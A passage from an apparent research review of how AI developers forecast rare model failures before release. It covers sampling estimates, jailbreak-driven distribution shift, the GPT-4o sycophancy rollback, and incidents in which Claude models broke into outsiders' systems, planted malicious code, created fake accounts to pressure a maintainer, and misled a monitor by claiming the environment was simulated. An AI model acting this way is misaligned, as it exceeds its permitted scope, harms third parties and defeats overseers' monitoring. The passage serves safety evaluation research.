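| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would appear to get at least one harmful response. The low figure for Olmo shows that the judge made such errors less often on Olmo's responses, but its error rate could be higher for other models.

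Corrected sampling gave estimates similar to those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. It could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also reduced the number of samples needed to measure sycophancy and made-up facts, with the largest gains where these behaviors were rarest. The evidence is much weaker for the published estimates below one in a million, one of which is $5\times10^{-12}$, because 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000.

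The estimates also show that a forecast for one wording of a request can be badly wrong for another. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was below one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording, a difference of more than five orders of magnitude.

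To forecast the riskiest query in a larger set, they estimated the elicitation probabilities of 30% of the reworded queries and used these to predict the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because they split the queries at random, so rewordings of nearly every original request would have appeared in both sets, and because the second set was only about 2.3 times as large as the first.

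The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but most outsiders don't. The unsafe version must also be able to produce every harmful response that the original can, or the estimate will miss some. The experiments covered only single responses from models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations but haven't tested them.

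### Working in stages without access to the weights

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's responses. They break one very rare event into several less rare ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The top tenth of 1,000 initial prompts gave responses of at least 878 tokens. Among variations on those prompts that also reached 878 tokens, the top tenth reached 1,719, and at the next stage the top tenth reached 8,118. At the last stage, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimated rate is

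$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.335\approx0.00034$$

This took 3,700 prompts, in which ordinary sampling would have found only about one case. The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting was 1.3%, from 1,900 prompts. Ordinary sampling would have found about 25 cases in that many, so the stages added little. Eshra and colleagues haven't checked the method's accuracy for much rarer events, where it would be most useful.

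The prompts were also very different from what people write. The method uses random numbers to pick 40 tokens from a small model's vocabulary, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. When the team generated the prompts with a different small model, the estimated rate of overlong responses for one Nemotron model fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same set of prompts.

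### What if users send different queries after release?

These methods can forecast a model's behavior in real use only if the test queries are drawn from the same mix as the queries the deployed model receives. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but don't test what happens when it is false. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password task, taking the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack made the squared error about 4.5 times as large.

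Attackers choose their queries deliberately rather than at random. Suppose 100,000 conversations without a failure have shown that the failure rate is at most 3 per 100,000. After release, someone finds a jailbreak that works half the time and shares it. Once the jailbreak makes up one query in 10,000, it alone produces 5 failures per 100,000 responses. The original bound was correct for the tested traffic, but it no longer holds because the traffic has changed. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the attackers never adjusted their queries in response to the model, so the results don't show how accurate the forecasts would be against attackers who do.

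New tools and uses cause a similar problem without any attacker. If a developer connects a model to users' bank accounts, no earlier conversation shows how the model uses a payment tool, so even oversampling risky conversations wouldn't help, as Williams and colleagues point out.

A test set can also closely resemble real traffic and still lead to a wrong forecast of rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, if the number of queries in use is large enough, two sets of queries can be arbitrarily close by standard measures of distance while their riskiest queries differ by any amount. This is possible because such measures mostly reflect common queries.

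One partial answer is to test on a much broader mix of inputs than people currently send. If no input is more than $K$ times as common in use as in the test, and the model responds to it in the same way, then

$$r_{\text{use}}\le K\,r_{\text{test}}$$

With $K=1{,}000$, showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million responses in use requires showing that it occurs less than once in a billion in the test, which is one reason to want methods that can estimate such small probabilities. Wu and Hilton suggest using a very broad mix to look for a model that behaves well in training but would do something catastrophic after release. However, a specific jailbreak of a few hundred tokens would be so improbable in any broad mix that $K$ would be enormous, so this bound gives little protection against an attacker who finds one.

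Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast during deployment by continuing to measure the elicitation probabilities of real queries and refitting the line as the riskiest queries change. This would let the forecast follow gradual changes in use, but a sudden change could still cause harm before the new queries affected the line.

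## What have pre-release tests missed, and how much should a release decision rest on them?

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update on users before releasing it to everyone, but measured the wrong thing. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had attacked real computer systems, in a kind of situation its pre-release audits had never covered. Larger test samples would probably not have prevented either failure.

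### An update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem and started restoring the previous version the next day.

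A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that results from tests on fixed prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing the results with the old version's. Those users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance.

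The A/B test avoided most of the usual causes of unrepresentative results, because real users wrote the prompts and reacted to the answers inside the actual product. But it measured things like thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which sycophancy could improve because people often like agreeable answers. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, and believes this probably contributed to the problem. Because the company trained the model partly on the same signal it then used as evidence of quality, the model was likely to do well in the test whether or not its answers had become better for users.

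Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI weighed this impression against good test results and favourable user data, and released the update. It later called that the wrong decision. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the only evidence is qualitative.

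Replaying old conversations might have revealed the change, but only if a grader had checked for sycophancy or it had come up in an open-ended audit. OpenAI's account gives no rate of sycophancy before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how large a change the tests missed.

### Attacks during security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, covering seven runs, in which four Claude models broke into systems belonging to outsiders. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve getting secret data from a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is normal for such exercises, they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released products. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software in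 a public repository and later got into a security company's database.

None of this happened in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and found that the safeguards in its general-release product would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A forecast of Claude's behaviour in everyday conversations could have been accurate despite these incidents. But some organisations that use the Mythos models work in cybersecurity, and their normal work is much closer to a long hacking exercise.

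Anthropic's pre-release audits had found milder forms of the same faults but had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Claude Fable 5, for example, had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, had also tested Mythos 5 before its release, using 38 of its hardest software tasks, but these measured what the model could do rather than how it would behave.

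In one case, pre-release tests did favor the version of a model that now seems the better choice. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, the first with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle, and the second without them. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs. That version also scored about as well as an earlier model, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

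If "runs" here means training runs, comparing the decline with normal variation helps to show whether leaving out the exercises caused it. But a release decision depends on whether this version behaves worse, whatever the cause. More testing of the two versions could have settled that for the situations the tests covered.

The security exercises were of a kind that Anthropic regularly runs before a release, so a test can produce the worst behaviour without anyone noticing. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after assembling further transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The low rate obtained by dividing seven runs by 481 million wouldn't show how often a model misbehaves when it has an impossible task and an open connection, since most of those transcripts presumably involved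 neither.

More automated reading might not have helped either. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A grader with this weakness would undercount the behaviour both in a simulation and in production.

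### Recreating the incidents

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. An automated auditor ran each exercise, and Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The difference between the two newer models could easily be due to chance.

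Anthropic doesn't treat these figures as estimates of how often models fail in real use. The auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour, and every model that took a harmful action had also said, correctly, that something in the simulated situation was fake. Anthropic also doesn't know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise in deployment. A failure rate of 82% under those conditions would add about 8 failures per 100,000 tasks if one task in 10,000 had them, but about 0.008 per 100,000 if one in ten million did.

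The rates also varied widely between scenarios. When Anthropic gave models ordinary coding work that they couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of their simulated environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst model here too, although its chart shows a rate of 70% for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a third scenario, based on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, no production model carried out the attack.

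Anthropic also gave newer models the original transcripts up to the point just before a harmful step. Opus 5 avoided that step every time when continuing the Mythos 5 transcript, but almost never when continuing the transcript from an internal research model.

The UK AI Security Institute had a separate incident in July 2026, during tests in which agents were deliberately given internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 runs out of 122, across several models, in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*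 (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during a long task. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, they added up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the team instead asked it directly about the attack, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The team then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

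Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Both results are stronger evidence against self-report than the questionnaire studies provide, because the questions concerned the exact action the model was about to take.

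Anthropic's experiments suggest that a test of a single response can also mislead. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task shortly before harmful steps. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A test that states a rule and checks only the next response would measure the higher rate and miss the drop.

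Järviniemi and colleagues then wrote 100 new simulated scenarios and recorded how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table shows their results next to Anthropic's.

| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

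Mythos 5 did by far the worst of the four models on both tests, so a developer choosing among them would have learned the same thing from either test. But the two rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. Different definitions must explain much of this gap, since Anthropic also counted actions such as faking an identity. The scenarios differed too. Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before the UK test ended, so its 8% may be too low.

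The low rates for newer Claude models may not mean they are safer in real use. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, while later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from evaluation awareness.

### Predicting the results of unseen tests

One way to find out whether a developer understands its model is to make it predict test results that it hasn't seen. Chan calls this a prediction evaluation and describes how a regulator might run one:

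1. The developer submits a model and its own test results.
2. The regulator prepares new tests of the same general kind, with more varied inputs.
3. The developer gets a detailed description of the new tests but has no chance to run them.
4. For each test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed at the task.
5. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

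If the developer does little better than chance, its claims about how the model will behave in use deserve less trust. The regulator could then demand more tests or closer monitoring, or block the release. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size. That would show whether the developer's detailed knowledge helped.

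OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 resemble this procedure, except that they predicted behavior in production traffic, which is harder to predict and more relevant than results on unseen tests. But OpenAI owned the data, made the forecasts and scored them, whereas in Chan's example a regulator does the scoring.

Chan raises the objection that a developer who is unsure how far its results carry over could run a wider range of tests. If those results also look good, the developer might be justified in thinking the model safe, even if some of them were surprising. Prediction accuracy might also vary so little between developers that measuring it in each case would waste effort.

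Wider testing is probably the better use of money when a developer already knows which situations it has neglected. A prediction evaluation instead measures how often the developer is surprised, and frequent surprises on new tests are a reason to expect more after release. Neither approach reliably covers a situation nobody has thought of. For example, a regulator that had never considered an impossible security exercise wouldn't have put one in the test set.

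A developer that underestimates a dangerous capability may release a model that does serious harm, while an overestimate usually leads only to unnecessary caution. A regulator could penalise underestimates more heavily, but Chan warns that this would encourage developers to exaggerate.

Suppose a developer must predict whether its model can do some dangerous task, and it loses nine points for a wrong "no" and one point for a wrong "yes". If it thinks the chance of success is $p$, it loses $9p$ on average by answering "no" and $1-p$ by answering "yes", so "yes" is the better answer whenever $p$ is above 0.1. A developer that knows only that models succeed at a fifth of such tasks should therefore always answer "yes", which loses an average of 0.8 points per task, compared with 1.8 for always answering "no". It would be wrong 80% of the time, and the regulator would learn nothing about the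 model from its answers.

Chan suggests judging the developer's reasoning as well as its answers, or penalising those who consistently overestimate. Another option is to ask for probabilities and grade them with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Only the release decision would then take into account that one mistake is worse than the other. If releasing a model with a serious fault is 19 times as bad as delaying a sound one, the developer should delay whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 5%. This works only if the developer cares about its score, because one that mainly wants approval still has a reason to understate the risk.

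### Outcomes that nobody sees

A developer with a threshold of 5% would delay a model that had a 10% chance of a serious fault. Nine out of ten such models would have been fine, but nobody would find out which ones.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported. The public never used the model, so there is no data on its behavior in deployment to compare with the test results. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but it is a different model, so its behavior can't show how GPT-6.1 would have behaved.

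Suppose a developer tests 50 candidate models, shelves the 10 with the worst forecasts and releases the other 40, of which three turn out to have serious faults. The developer then knows that 3 of its 40 favourable forecasts were wrong, but it can't tell how many of the 10 unfavourable ones were, because those models were never released. Banks have the same problem checking credit scores, because they see repayments only from the people they lent to. The published record of forecasts therefore shows how often developers missed a problem in a model they released, but not how often they held back a sound one.

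Developers also try to fix what a forecast reveals. If a simulation predicts 200 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 responses, and a change to the system prompt brings the actual rate down to 50, the forecast will look four times too high even though it led to the fix. A fair test would need a second forecast, made after the change. Anthropic has now made its recreated incidents a standard part of pre-release testing. This should help prevent similar failures, but good results on these scenarios will gradually become weaker evidence about situations Anthropic hasn't thought of.

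The way people use a model can also change. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Sycophancy does more damage in that setting than in a request for a recipe, so it could have become more harmful even if the model was no more sycophantic than before. Releasing a new model can itself change how people use it.

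Developers can observe some of the missing outcomes by releasing a model in stages. If employees use the model first, the developer can check its forecast for that group even if the public release never happens. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. Neither group is a random sample of users, and a developer can't responsibly give even volunteers a model that it expects to do severe harm.

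### What a forecast can support

A numerical forecast has advantages over a general judgement that a model seems safe. Other people can check it against the outcome if the developer publishes both. The developer can compare it with the figure for the previous model and decide in advance how large an increase would stop the release. OpenAI's failure to predict the rise in calculator hacking is easy to see because the team had registered a figure. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh its testers' unease about GPT-4o against the user data. But that user data was also quantitative, so putting a number on a forecast helps only if the number measures the right thing.

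For the most severe harms, developers currently rely on a different kind of argument. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic combines claims about its models' behaviour with claims about their abilities. For example, it claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they conceal. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

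Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They found Anthropic's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

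If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, a developer doesn't need to forecast how often it would try. But this argument gets weaker as models improve. In the UK institute's 100 scenarios, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but when it stopped short, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. The more capable GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, although Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its figure hard to interpret. Treating GPT-5.5's zero as evidence of good character that would carry over to the next models would therefore have led to a wrong prediction.

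In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. A safety case that depends on a model's limited ability may therefore need updating more often than new models come out.

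METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals over assessing a single model at its public release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes a similar case, using the example of Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model. Anthropic reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours before more of its employees used it, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only during that wider use. The institute considers pre-release testing necessary, but would shift the emphasis to staged release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether a model may stay in use.

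How much a release decision can rest on a forecast depends largely on whether the developer can undo the damage. Once OpenAI decided to restore the old GPT-4o, it needed about 24 hours to do so. A checked forecasting method is a reasonable main basis for deciding whether to release an updated chat model if a grader can recognise its faults and the developer can reverse them within days. An agent that can delete data or attack other systems may do lasting harm in a single run. A forecast of harmful behaviour is still a good reason to delay such an agent, but a favourable forecast is not enough to justify releasing it without limits on what it can access and monitoring that can stop it.
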